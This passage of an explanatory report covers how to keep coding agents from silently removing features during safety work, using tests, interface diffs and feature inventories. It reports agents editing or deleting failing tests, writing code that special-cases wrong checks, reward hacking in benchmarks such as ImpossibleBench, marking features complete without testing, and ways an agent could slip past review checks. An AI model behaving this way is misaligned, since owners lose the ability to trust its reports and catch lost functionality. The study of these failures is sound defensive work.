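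Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the tests, and smaller models in the Cursor code editor wrote them. Each test had to pass on the existing code. The model had a limited number of attempts to fix a failing test, and tests that still failed were discarded. Mutation testing then removed tests that couldn't detect deliberate faults. A developer reviewed each round, corrected code where necessary, and accepted or rejected the result.

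The models produced 382 tests in hours, a job that Smolić and colleagues estimate would have taken people weeks. With supporting code, the tests came to about 16,000 lines. In the modules with the most logic, they ran 67.85% of the lines and 78.12% of the branches (the paths code can take at each decision).

Nearly 40% of the tests that the models wrote on their own raised coverage but were ineffective, so the process needed mutation testing. The models also tended to emphasise good measurements and leave out poor ones unless the researchers pressed them.

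The study doesn't measure what is lost by discarding tests that kept failing. When a test fails on working code, the model may have misunderstood what the code does. Feathers's recipe is to keep such a test and correct its expected result. Discarding it can leave the code's most surprising behaviour unrecorded, and a later change is most likely to break that behaviour.

During the refactoring, the models could edit the test files only in rare cases, such as when a variable was renamed. They moved most of the code out of one overloaded layer into several new ones. Smolić and colleagues say the application's visible behaviour stayed the same, but they don't report how often the tests caught a mistake, how many regressions appeared later or how often a developer had to step in. The study therefore shows that models can produce a large set of tests quickly, but not how many regressions those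 tests prevented.

*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents preserve behaviour when they refactor much larger amounts of code. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 87 projects, and the developers' own solutions changed an average of 2,605 lines across 92 files. It relies on the projects' existing tests, with an average of about 1,640 per task.

Thillen and colleagues run these tests five times on the original code and five times on the developers' refactored version. The agent's version must have at least as many passes as the lowest total from those ten runs, and no more failures than the highest total. This allows for tests that fail at random, but it can miss regressions because it compares totals instead of individual tests.

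A second check tests whether the agent did the refactoring. About 81 rules per task cover old code patterns that should be gone and new ones that should be present. If the agent's version meets the test limits, its score is the share of rules it satisfies. Otherwise, its score is zero. The agent therefore gains nothing by leaving the code alone or by breaking it.

With detailed instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met the test limits in 76% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43%. Both models, which date from 2025, often broke something even though the limits were lenient. Sonnet 4.5 ran the tests more often, but it made indiscriminate search-and-replace edits across whole projects, while GPT-5.2 edited each place separately.

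### Tests written for a single change

Meta generates tests for individual code changes, then discards them. Harman and colleagues distinguish "hardening" tests, which pass now and protect against future mistakes, from "catching" tests, which fail now because the proposed change contains a mistake. A characterisation test starts as a hardening test when the owner writes it and becomes a catching test if the agent's change makes it fail.

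*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for tests that pass on the old version of the code and fail on the new one. A language model reads the change, its title and its summary, infers what the programmer was trying to do and lists what could go wrong. The system adds each of those mistakes to a copy of the old code and writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the faulty copy. It then runs the tests on the real change. A simpler method treats the change itself as the mistake and writes tests that distinguish it from the old version.

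The first method found at least one behaviour difference in 7.9% of the changes for which it generated tests, compared with 4.0% for the simpler method. Most of the differences were intentional, so language models and fixed rules filtered them before human review, which cut the amount of review by about 70%. Over about six weeks in 2025, the researchers asked 41 engineers whether a difference was expected. Eight confirmed that it was a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. The researchers had chosen these cases because they seemed likely to be bugs, and nobody knows how many bugs the system missed.

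The engineers didn't have to read any test code. They were asked, for example, whether they expected an expression to change from true to false, and they could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. A similar question would work for notekit's owner, such as "`load` used to read pickle files and now rejects them. Is that expected?"

The system infers the purpose of a change partly from its title and summary, so a coding agent could mislead it. With a summary such as "Hardened input handling", it might treat the loss of the pickle option as intended. The owner's original request would be a better guide. Meta (2026) also points out that these tests need no maintenance because nobody keeps them. Unlike characterisation tests, however, they can't protect the same feature from the next change.

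Some tools instead look for tests that fail before a change and pass after it. *ADAPT* (2026) generates such tests for pull requests so that nobody later brings back the old behaviour. This is useful when the change is correct. For Change D, such a test could require `share` to stop at 10 recipients.

### When a good fix fails the tests

Characterisation tests record bugs and vulnerabilities along with intended behaviour. A correct security fix may therefore make some of them fail, and an agent told to keep every test passing might leave the vulnerability in place. For example, the OpenSC fix that returns an error where the program used to continue would fail a test that recorded the old result.

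The owner can avoid much of this problem by recording legitimate uses of a risky feature instead of successful attacks. A test that loads an ordinary note from a pickle file would still pass if the agent wrote a restricted loader, but it would fail if the agent removed the feature, as in Change B.

Some fixes will still change behaviour that the owner has recorded, so each test needs a label that shows whether anyone has confirmed the behaviour as a requirement. In the passage that alvarogarcia7 quotes, Feathers recommends keeping a test of unexpected behaviour, marking it as suspicious and finding out what a fix would affect. In notekit, the label could look like this:

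```python
@pytest.mark.record("Unconfirmed. Pickle can run code. Ask the owner.")
def test_load_currently_reads_pickle_notes():
    assert load("old_note.pickle", "pickle") == "Minutes"
```

The agent should leave a failing characterisation test unchanged and report it to the owner, who decides whether the change is a mistake or a justified removal. If the owner approves the change, the replacement test should go in a separate commit so that reviewers can see the change was deliberate. If nobody knows whether users need the old behaviour, someone has to find out. Early in his career, Feathers fixed what he had been told was a bug, and users complained because they had come to depend on it.

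This process takes time, and one good fix can make dozens of records fail for the same reason. An owner who has to approve each failure separately may soon approve them all without reading them. The agent should therefore group the failures by cause and ask about each cause once.

### What the tests catch in notekit

Suppose that the owner recorded these four calls before the agent started work:

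| Change | Recorded call | Old version | Agent's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `run_macro("sum 4 5")` | Returns 9 | The function doesn't exist |
| B | `load("old_note.pickle", "pickle")` | Returns the note | Raises "unknown format" |
| C | `fetch` with an address that redirects | Returns the destination page | Doesn't reach the destination page |
| D | `share` with 25 people | Sends 25 notes | Sends 10 notes |

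All four tests fail on the agent's version. The test for Change C detects the change only because the address redirects. With an ordinary address, `fetch` would return the same page in both versions, and the test would pass. Similarly, the test for Change D needs more than 10 recipients to detect the change.

The way the test file imports notekit also affects which losses the owner sees. If the file begins with `from notekit import run_macro`, Python can't load it after Change A, so none of its tests run. The owner would see one error about macros and no sign of the other three losses. If the file uses `import notekit` and calls `notekit.run_macro` inside the macro test, the missing function makes only that test fail, and the rest still run.

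## What does comparing the public interface before and after show?

Comparing the public interface of two versions shows which functions, parameters and defaults a change removed or altered. It needs no tests, so it can find losses in features nobody thought to record with a characterisation test. But it covers only how callers use the software, not what the software does in response.

### How the comparison works

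A comparison tool parses both versions, which means working out the structure of the code, usually without running it. It then lists every public item with its signature. A function's signature is its name and its parameters, with any default values and declared types. Finally, the tool matches the items in the two lists and classifies each difference. For notekit, the result would be:

| Old version | Agent's version | Result |
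|---|---|---|
| `run_macro(text)` | None | Removed |
| `load(path, format)` | `load(path, format)` | Same |
| `fetch(url, follow_redirects=True)` | `fetch(url, follow_redirects=False)` | Changed |
| `share(note, recipients)` | `share(note, recipients)` | Same |

An item that appears only in the new version counts as added. Additions can also break existing code. If a function gains a required parameter, every existing call to it fails.

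The result depends on which items the tool treats as public. Python programmers mark a name as private by starting it with an underscore. *Checking APIs*, the guide to the Python comparison tool Griffe, notes that there is no agreed definition of "public" beyond that convention. In Rust, a programmer can mark a function as public but put it inside a private module. *SemVer in Rust* (2024) explains that other packages can't reach that function, so deleting it doesn't break them.

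Comparison tools usually match items by name, so a renamed function looks like one removal and one addition. The review *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* describes methods that suggest a replacement for a missing function by comparing signatures, text and the calls between functions. This can help a reviewer tell whether a function was renamed or removed, but the suggested replacement may do less than the original.

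Some changes, such as a new default value or two parameters swapping places, may not cause an error. Griffe reports these too, although according to its guide, some people wouldn't count them as breaking the interface.

### From a difference to a version number

Many projects use semantic versioning to tell users whether a new version is compatible with the old one. Under the rules in SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a version has three numbers, such as 2.4.1, and the type of change determines which one goes up:

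- The last number (patch) goes up for bug fixes that don't break existing callers.
- The middle number (minor) goes up for compatible additions.
- The first number (major) goes up for any incompatible change to the public interface.

If notekit is at version 2.4.1, deleting `run_macro` requires version 3.0.0. Before that, the project should publish at least one minor version that marks the function as due for removal. These rules apply only if the project has declared its public interface, and they don't protect users of versions below 1.0.0, where anything may change.

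A higher version number signals a loss of functionality, but it doesn't mean anyone approved that loss. Some tools check only whether the number fits the change. According to *SemVer in Rust*, cargo-semver-checks works out which part of the version number has increased, then looks for changes that kind of release doesn't allow. An agent could therefore pass the check by deleting `run_macro` and raising the version to 3.0.0. The owner should decide what kind of release to make before the agent starts, and review any change to the version number.

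Rust's policy lets maintainers publish a critical security fix in a minor version even if it breaks existing programs, because leaving users vulnerable may do more harm than breaking their builds. It leaves that judgement to the maintainer.

Even experienced developers accidentally break semantic versioning rules. Researchers used cargo-semver-checks to scan more than 14,000 releases of the 1,000 most popular Rust packages. *SemVer in Rust* reports that over 3% of the releases broke the rules, and that more than one in six packages had at least one such release. The original report, *semver violations are common better tooling is the answer*, counts 3,062 verified violations, including 267 missing functions across 50 releases. The true numbers are probably higher, since the tool could find only the kinds of violation it had checks for.

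### Tools for four kinds of interface

**Griffe** compares two points in a Python project's Git history. With the labels `before` and `after` from the earlier regression run, the owner of notekit could use this command:

```bash
griffe check notekit --base after --against before
```

In Griffe's format, the report would look roughly like this, with invented line numbers:

```text
notekit.py:12: run_macro: Public object was removed
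notekit.py:31: fetch(follow_redirects): Parameter default was changed: True -> False
```

The owner can read these two lines much faster than the full diff. A project can also run the command on every pull request, and the check fails if Griffe finds a breaking change.

**cargo-semver-checks** does the same job for Rust. It checks the structured description that Rust's documentation tool produces of each version for particular kinds of breakage. By 2026 it had 245 checks, according to Rust's plan *Continue resolving cargo-semver-checks blockers for merging into cargo*. It still couldn't detect a parameter changing from a number to text, which would break every caller. The plan also proposes building the tool into the command that publishes a Rust package, with an option to override a failed check. A project that lets agents publish packages would need to decide whether the agents may use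 that option.

**API Extractor** writes a summary of a TypeScript package's public interface to a text file, which the project stores in Git with the code. When a developer changes a signature, the pull request check fails unless the file is updated too. Rush Stack's *The API report* explains that a project can require a particular person's approval for any pull request that changes this file. The approval rule is important because building the package locally updates the file automatically, so an agent could delete a function, rebuild the package, commit the new summary and pass the check. Cornerstone.js' *API Updating* describes a similar process, in which a developer accepts an intended change by running one command and committing the new summary files, but neither process can verify that the change was intended.

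**oasdiff** compares web interface descriptions written in OpenAPI, a standard format that lists a service's addresses, the inputs they accept and the replies they give. Tessl's *openapi contract diff* includes an example report for a service that lists pets. The only error it lists is that the new description no longer includes the reply for a successful request.

Since oasdiff compares descriptions, it can miss a change in the code. If an agent deletes an address from the program but leaves the description alone, the two descriptions match. CodeRabbit, an automated code-review service, runs oasdiff only if the pull request changes a description file. A project can reduce this risk by generating a description from the code of each version.

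### Flags, settings, routes and permissions

The same method works for anything that a program can list. Suppose that notekit also has a command-line tool and a small web service. The owner could write a script that prints every command-line flag, default setting and route (an address and the type of request it accepts), along with the permission each route requires. Running the script on both versions and comparing the output might give:

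```diff
 flag     notekit export --format
-flag     notekit import --keep-links
-setting  max_upload_mb = 50
+setting  max_upload_mb = 5
 route    GET /notes             permission: member
-route    POST /notes/share      permission: member
+route    POST /notes/share      permission: admin
```

Here, the agent has removed a flag, cut the upload limit from 50 megabytes to 5, and stopped ordinary members from sharing notes. A list of Python functions might not show any of these changes.

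For settings, the script should print the value the program uses when the user hasn't chosen one. Reading a single configuration file isn't enough, because the code or the server's environment may override its values.

A comparison of permissions needs to cover both additions and removals. If a route starts to require a permission, some users lose access, and if it stops requiring one, strangers may gain access. The list of rules in pkg.go.dev's *checker* (2023), a copy of oasdiff's code, has separate names for added and removed security requirements, and for added and removed scopes, which are named permissions such as "read notes". But a script can list only the permissions that a program declares, so its list stays the same if the agent writes `if not user.is_admin: raise PermissionError` inside the function that handles sharing.

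### How often agents and people change interfaces

Ferdous and colleagues looked for breaking changes in pull requests to popular Python projects on GitHub. They started with 7,191 pull requests by agents and 1,402 by people. Keeping only those labelled as features, fixes, performance improvements, refactoring or chores (routine upkeep) left 4,798 by agents and 1,026 by people. They split these into patches, each covering the changes to one file in one commit, and left out tests and examples.

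They used 17 patterns from AexPy, another comparison tool for Python, to find breaking changes. The patterns cover removals, modifications and additions. *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* (2024) gives removed modules and new required parameters as examples of what AexPy detects.

The patterns matched 805 of 23,333 agent patches (3.45%) and 2,733 of 36,991 human patches (7.40%). The results by task were less favourable to agents:

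| Task | Agent patches with a potential breaking change | Human patches with a potential breaking change |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Agents therefore did worse than people at refactoring and chores, where users normally expect the interface to stay the same. The lower rates for features and fixes fit the finding that agents often add code around old code instead of deleting it.

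At least one potential breaking change appeared in 21.18% of human pull requests and 11.3% of agent ones. This doesn't show that agents are more careful than people, because the human pull requests were much larger, with about 36 patches each compared with about five for agents. The percentages imply that an affected human pull request had about 13 matching patches on average, while an affected agent one had fewer than two. A small number of large redesigns could account for much of the human rate. The study also counts every breaking change the same way, whether or not maintainers wanted it.

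The detection method may count some private changes as breaking. AexPy compares complete versions of a program, but Ferdous and colleagues had only diffs, so they rebuilt fragments of the old and new code from each hunk and parsed those. A fragment may not show whether a function sits inside another function, where outside callers can't reach it. The method also compares structure, so it can't detect a change in a function's behavior if the signature stays the same.

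Two of the researchers reviewed 94 randomly chosen matches. One confirmed 90 and the other 88, so most matches were real changes to an interface. But the sample combined agent and human patches, and only about 21 of the matches would have come from agent patches. The researchers didn't review patches without a match, so nobody knows how many breaking changes the patterns missed.

Ferdous and colleagues also tested whether a confidence score attached to each agent pull request could identify the safe ones. Nearly all the scores were 8, 9 or 10 out of 10. The rate of potential breaking changes was 3.94% at a score of 8, 3.96% at 9 and 3.16% at 10, so a reviewer who skipped the pull requests scored 10 would miss more than half of the breaking changes. Ferdous and colleagues treat the score as the agent's confidence in its work but don't explain where it came from. It might instead measure how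 confident a person or model was when assigning the task label, in which case there is little reason to expect it to predict breakage.

### Hyrum's law

A code change can break existing programs even if the public interface stays the same. Google's book on software engineering explains this with Hyrum's law, which holds that once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the developers promise in the documentation.

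The book's example is the order in which a program lists the items in a set. Many languages don't guarantee a particular order, but programmers write code that relies on the one they see. Some languages now shuffle the order to discourage this, but some programs use the shuffled order as a source of random numbers and would break if the shuffling stopped.

In notekit, `share` returns receipts such as "sent to ana". A user's script might add whatever follows "sent to" to a list of contacts. If an agent changes the wording to "delivered: ana", the script fails, even though `share` still has the same name and parameters.

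*Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* summarises a study of Java packages in which 2.30% of version updates changed behaviour in a way that affected the tests of programs using the package. The figure is probably too low, because those tests may have missed other changes.

Taken literally, Hyrum's law would make almost every change a breaking change. Rust's policy allows for this by requiring a new major version only for the more serious breaking changes. For example, adding a function can break a program that already has one of the same name, but libraries could hardly improve without adding functions. Maintainers have to decide which behaviour to protect, since they can't determine this from a list of signatures.

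### What the comparison catches in notekit

The comparison catches Change A, because `run_macro` has disappeared from the list. It also catches Change C, as long as the tool records default values. If the old signature had been `fetch(url, follow_redirects=None)`, with the real default chosen inside the function, the agent could have changed that default without altering the signature.

It misses Change D. The limit of 10 recipients is in the body of `share`, and the signature is the same in both versions.

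Change B depends on how the owner declared the `format` parameter. Notekit's signature says only that `load` takes a format, so losing one of the two formats leaves no trace in it. The owner could have listed the allowed values as part of the parameter's type:

```diff
-def load(path, format: Literal["json", "pickle"]):
+def load(path, format: Literal["json"]):
```

A tool that records the whole signature would then show the loss. Griffe might still miss it, because its guide does not list changes to parameter types. By contrast, cargo-semver-checks reports when a Rust package removes a value from a public list of options, and according to Tessl's guide, oasdiff does the same for a web interface.

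But all of these tools rely on the declaration being accurate. Python doesn't enforce declared types when a program runs, so the agent could delete the two lines that load pickle files and leave `"pickle"` in the signature. The interface would look unchanged, but notekit would no longer read pickle files.

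## What should a feature inventory contain, and who may change it?

A feature inventory lists what people can do with the software, so it can expose the loss of the pickle format even if the signature of `load` stays the same. Each entry should contain:

- what a user can do, in words that a user would recognise
- any limit that matters, such as a number of people or a file size
- the evidence that it works, usually a test
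- the owner, who decides whether the requirement may change
- the status, which records the result of the latest check

An entry for notekit's `share` function could look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "share-group",
  "user_can": "Share a note with at least 25 people",
  "limit": "Every recipient gets the note",
  "evidence": "test_25_people_receive_the_note",
  "owner": "notekit's owner",
  "status": "passing"
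}
```

Suppose that the owner had written four entries before the agent started work. Suppose also that the agent, after deleting `run_macro`, tidied the inventory by deleting the entry for macros. The results would be:

| What a user can do | Evidence | Result after the agent's change |
|---|---|---|
| Share a note with at least 25 people | Count the notes that arrive | Fails, because only 10 arrive |
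| Open an old note saved as a pickle file | Load a sample file | Fails with "unknown format" |
| Run a macro that adds up expenses | Run a sample macro | The entry has disappeared |
| Open a note saved as JSON | Load a sample file | Passes |

If the owner checks only the agent's copy of the inventory, two of its three entries fail and nothing mentions macros. The check should therefore start from the old inventory, just as a regression run starts from the old tests:

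```python
for entry in old_inventory:
    if entry["id"] not in new_ids:
        print("Missing:", entry["user_can"])
    elif not passes(entry["evidence"]):
        print("Failing:", entry["user_can"])
```

The hypothetical helper `passes` runs the named test and treats a missing test as a failure. If an agent deletes a test, the owner can see which feature the test covered and what users would lose, without reading any test code.

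### Anthropic's feature list

Anthropic's engineering post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a similar list for agents that build software over many sessions. The agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. When Anthropic asked its model Claude to build a large application, such as a copy of the claude.ai chat website, the agent tended to attempt everything at once and fill its context window halfway through a feature. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that some features worked and declare the job done.

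Anthropic had the agent expand the user's request in its first session into a list of over 200 features, all marked as failing. Each entry has a description, the steps for checking the feature and a field called `passes`. In later sessions, the agent worked on one feature at a time. It could change only the `passes` field, as ZhiKe AI explains in *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive*. The instructions called it "unacceptable to remove or edit tests" because this could lead to missing or buggy functionality. Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, still recommends that wording.

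Anthropic stored the list as JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text. But JSON doesn't prevent destructive edits, according to *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot*, the write-up of a talk by two Anthropic employees (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026).

Anthropic's rule needs to change for existing software. In a new project, features start out failing and the agent makes them work, but in existing software most features already work, and an agent that controls the status could leave a feature marked as passing after it stops working. ZhiKe AI reports that Claude often marked features as complete without testing them properly, and that it did much better when told to try them in a browser as a person would. For notekit, the test run should set the status, so the agent has no reason to edit the inventory.

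No study appears to have measured whether a feature list makes agents omit or remove fewer features. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) criticises Anthropic's post for giving no quantitative measures of success. Support for feature lists comes from practitioners' experience, mostly of building new software.

In a later post, Anthropic describes how a written specification helped expose omissions. One agent built a music production program, and a second agent tested it against the specification. The second agent found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound, and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. An inventory whose tests try each feature could expose stubs in the same way. But from a single run, we can't separate the effect of the specification from that of having a second agent.

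*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes another project, in which 31 rounds of auditing led to 201 fixes before a human ran the program. Some of those rounds checked the code against a frozen specification. With no comparison project, we can't tell how many of the defects an agent would have found without the specification. The experiment outlined earlier, on requests for safer code, could measure an inventory's effect directly if some of the agents also had one.

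### Removed requirements in specification tools

OpenSpec is an open-source tool for specification-driven development, in which an AI agent follows a written specification instead of its conversation with the user. Its main specs describe the system's current, agreed behaviour. They can serve as a feature inventory if each requirement also has an owner and evidence that it works.

A proposed change has its own folder. According to OpenSpec, the folder contains the reasons for the change, the technical design, a list of tasks and one or more delta specs. A delta spec lists only what changes, under the headings ADDED, MODIFIED, REMOVED and RENAMED. After the work is finished, OpenSpec merges the delta into the main specs. For notekit, a removal could look like this:

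```markdown
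## REMOVED Requirements

### Requirement: Open notes saved as pickle files
Reason: A malicious pickle file can run code on the server.
Migration: Run convert_pickle on trusted files to save them as JSON.
```

The section has to name an existing requirement, or the tool can't identify which requirement to delete. litespec, a similar tool, reports an error if a delta removes or modifies a requirement that doesn't exist. The reason and the migration path are for the reviewer, as in the declaration shown earlier.

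A separate heading makes a declared removal easy to find, but an agent can delete `run_macro` without listing it under that heading. The main specs would then still include macros, so the owner could find the loss by checking the new code against those specs, but not by checking it against the delta alone.

Behaviour can also vanish from the specification by accident. An OpenSpec requirement can include several scenarios, each describing what should happen in one situation. In March 2026, the contributor phuongvm (2026) reported that merging a modified requirement silently dropped every scenario that the delta didn't repeat. Suppose notekit had a requirement called "Open saved notes", with one scenario for JSON and another for pickle. A delta that contained only a new version of the JSON scenario would erase the pickle scenario from the main specs. The contributor's proposed fix keeps the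 unchanged scenarios and warns if their number falls unexpectedly.

### Why the inventory needs separate approval

An agent that can change the code, the tests and the inventory can keep all three consistent even when it removes a feature. If it deletes `run_macro`, the macro test and the macro entry, no check of the new version will fail. A specification tool doesn't prevent this by itself. For example, Tessl publishes an OpenSpec skill (a set of instructions for an agent) that tells the agent to remove from the main specs whatever a delta marks as removed.

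*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* distinguishes instructions to an agent from controls that the agent can't bypass. Telling the agent not to edit the inventory is only an instruction. For a control, the owner could keep the inventory somewhere the agent can't write, or require their own approval for any pull request that changes the file, as some projects do for summaries of their public interface.

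To remove the pickle option, an agent would then open a pull request that changes only the inventory and contains the declaration described earlier. The owner only has to decide whether notekit should stop opening these files, without searching hundreds of lines of code for that question. If the owner agrees, the agent can submit the code change.

Approval should cover edits as well as deletions. Changing "at least 25 people" to "at least 10 people" would make Change D pass without deleting an entry. A new entry doesn't weaken existing ones, so the agent can usually submit it with the new feature.

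OpenStack's *Tempest Test Removal Procedure* lets developers remove a test from Tempest, the test suite for OpenStack's cloud software, only if no outside user depends on the test.

A project can also phase out a requirement instead of removing it at once. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry, which sets standards for monitoring software, deprecated its requirements for compatibility with OpenCensus, an older system. OpenTelemetry's *Deprecating OpenCensus compatibility requirements* (2026) explains that new implementations no longer have to support OpenCensus, but existing compatibility code can stay for now. An inventory could mark such features as "deprecated".

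When a feature is removed, its entry should stay in the inventory with the status "removed", the reason and the name of the person who approved the removal. Tian Pan argues from experience in *What You Deleted Is Invisible to Your Coding Agent* that agents often recreate deleted code because they see the current files but not the reasons behind them. For example, a later agent might notice that notekit can't open some old files, and then restore the pickle loader along with its vulnerability. The entry would explain why the loader was removed, and its evidence would be the test that `load` refuses a malicious pickle file.

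### Building an inventory for existing software

In OpenSpec, an inventory can grow one change at a time. A capability that has no specification gets one when a change adds requirements for it. But features that nobody has changed for years, such as notekit's macros, might still have no entry when an agent starts making the software safer. To cover them, the owner has to gather information from several places:

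| Source | What it could add for notekit | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Old pickle files still open | Uses that nobody documented |
| Lists of functions, commands and routes | `run_macro` and `fetch` exist | What people use them for |
| Existing tests | Groups of 25 people matter | Every feature without a test |
| Usage logs | People use macros to add up expenses | Features that people rarely use |

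For a program with a screen, somebody should also go through every menu, including those that only administrators can see.

A coding agent can write the first draft of the inventory. SkillsMP's *Initializer*, a set of instructions for preparing a project for an agent, has an option to infer the feature list from the structure of existing code. Entries based only on code structure tend to be vague. For example, the signature `share(note, recipients)` shows that notekit can share notes, but not that people share them with groups of 25. The owner should therefore also give the agent the other sources and ask it to record where it found each feature.

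The agent can then propose a test for each entry and run it on the current version. If a test fails, a person has to decide whether the feature is broken, the test is wrong or the agent invented the feature. People should also add missing uses, correct the limits and assign owners. Someone who answers users' questions may do this better than the programmers.

The owner should finish the feature inventory before asking for safer code, because an agent that already has that request might leave risky features out of the draft. If the program is too large to cover all at once, the owner can start with features that run commands, open files, contact other computers or send messages, because a request for safer code is most likely to affect those.

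### Stale, missing and coarse entries

One objection to inventories is that they go out of date. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Reddit discussions, interviews with 21 practitioners and 266 active, popular code repositories, found that implementation detail may help agents but makes specifications prone to going out of date. Participants mainly described checking a specification against the code when they completed a change, not over time.

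Entries last longer if they describe results instead of code. "`share` calls `send` once for each person" becomes false if a developer starts sending notes in batches, but "25 people receive the note" remains true. Running every entry's test on every change exposes entries that no longer hold. The tests don't reveal features that have no entry, so reviewers need to ask for an entry whenever a pull request adds a feature.

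An inventory contains only what somebody thought of. None of notekit's four entries mentions web pages, so the inventory misses Change C, which stops `fetch` from following redirects. The owner can reduce this problem by comparing the inventory with a tool's list of public functions and requiring every function to have an entry or a reason for not having one. This would show that `fetch` has no entry. But if the owner then added "Save a web page in a note" and tested it only with an address that doesn't redirect, Change C would still pass.

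That last entry is too coarse. "Share a note" would be too coarse as well, because it would still be true after Change D, when notekit can still share a note with 10 people. OpenSpec's *Writing Good Specs* recommends that each requirement describe one behaviour that someone outside the code can observe. It gives "show an error banner when the upload exceeds 10 MB" as a better requirement than a promise to handle large uploads "gracefully". For `fetch`, a better entry would be "Save a web page in a note, even if its address redirects".

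More detailed entries take more work to maintain and can preserve mistakes. Prabaker and Wilson say the early lists of hundreds of features could force later sessions to carry out bad design decisions. Anthropic later had a planning agent write a broader specification, and two other agents agreed on detailed criteria for each part just before work on it began. One part of a game-making program had 27 criteria.

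A detailed entry for existing software can turn accidental behavior into a requirement, such as notekit sending two copies to a recipient whose name is repeated. The owner should include a detail only if changing it would stop people from doing something they rely on. The entry for `share` should specify the number of recipients but omit the wording of the receipts, unless the owner knows of a script that reads them.

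## Why do agents edit or disable failing tests, and what reduces it?

When a change makes a test fail, a coding agent can correct the code or alter the test. Altering the test is right if someone has changed the requirement, but wrong if the code change broke existing functionality. The failure message looks the same in both cases. Notekit's agent had just decided that a limit of 10 recipients would make notekit safer (Change D), so it had a reason to treat the failing test with 25 recipients as out of date and edit it (Change E).

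Whether such an edit is test tampering depends on authority. If the owner had asked for a limit of 10 people, that request would have authorised the new test too. "Make notekit safe to expose to the public" mentions no limit, so Change E is test tampering. Disclosure is a separate matter, and it affects how easily somebody can catch a mistake:

| | The agent reports the edit | The agent doesn't mention it |
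|---|---|---|
| **The owner authorised the new limit** | Legitimate update | Legitimate update that a reviewer may struggle to confirm |
| **Nobody authorised it** | Test tampering that the owner can easily reverse | Test tampering that may go unnoticed |

An agent can't decide whether to delete a failing test by checking whether the tested code still exists. Milanese and colleagues cite an older study of six Java programs, in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the tested code was gone. Deleting such tests is sensible in ordinary work, but after a safety-motivated removal, the code is gone because the agent deleted it. If notekit had a test for `run_macro`, Change A would make it fail, and deleting the test would also remove the evidence that functionality was lost.

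### Tests that contradict the instructions

Test tampering is hard to count in ordinary work because someone has to judge whether each edit was justified. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem with tasks that an agent can pass only by breaking its instructions. It uses a language model to alter the tests in two existing benchmarks so that the tests contradict the written specification. In some versions, one expected value is wrong. For example, a test might require that 7 is not a prime number. In others, a new check contradicts an existing one.

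The agent could read and edit the tests, but it was instructed to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that followed these instructions would therefore pass none of the tasks.

The researchers altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory checks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Violations were far less common on the shorter problems, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those with one wrong value.

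On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, test edits made up more than 79% of the violations by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods, and often left the tests unchanged and wrote code that passed them without following the specification.

An agent can correctly identify an error in a test and still violate its instructions by fixing it. One altered test for scikit-learn contained a false claim about how Python copies a class. Claude Sonnet 3.7 explained the error in a comment and corrected the test, although its instructions said not to modify it. The correction did no harm, but an agent that corrects every test it believes to be wrong will also change tests it has misunderstood.

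ImpossibleBench has a clear specification and a wrong test, whereas notekit has a vague request and a correct test. Telling agents to look critically at the tests helps in the benchmark, but it could encourage notekit's agent to declare the sharing test wrong. No study appears to have measured how often agents alter a correct test after removing functionality for safety.

### Newer models

All the models in that study date from 2025, and results for later models vary widely. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published rates of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. According to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8% across 25 test scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 had 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 had 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen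 më rrallë* reports that Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and keeps editorial control. The rates cover reward hacking in general, so they don't show how often each model edited tests.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran three newer Claude models on the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench. On tasks with one wrong value, Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 (43%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 (5.6%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60 (3.3%). None of them passed a task with contradictory checks. Every violation involved code written to fit the wrong check, and no agent left an edited test behind. Sonnet broke the rules far more often than both the stronger Opus and the weaker Haiku, so the rates did not simply rise with a model's strength.

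Developers also publish results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety. *Reward Hacking* summarises Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. On impossible coding problems, the model cheated in 37.5% of cases, and in 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The figures for the earlier Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. These problems are Anthropic's own, so the percentages aren't comparable with those from ImpossibleBench.

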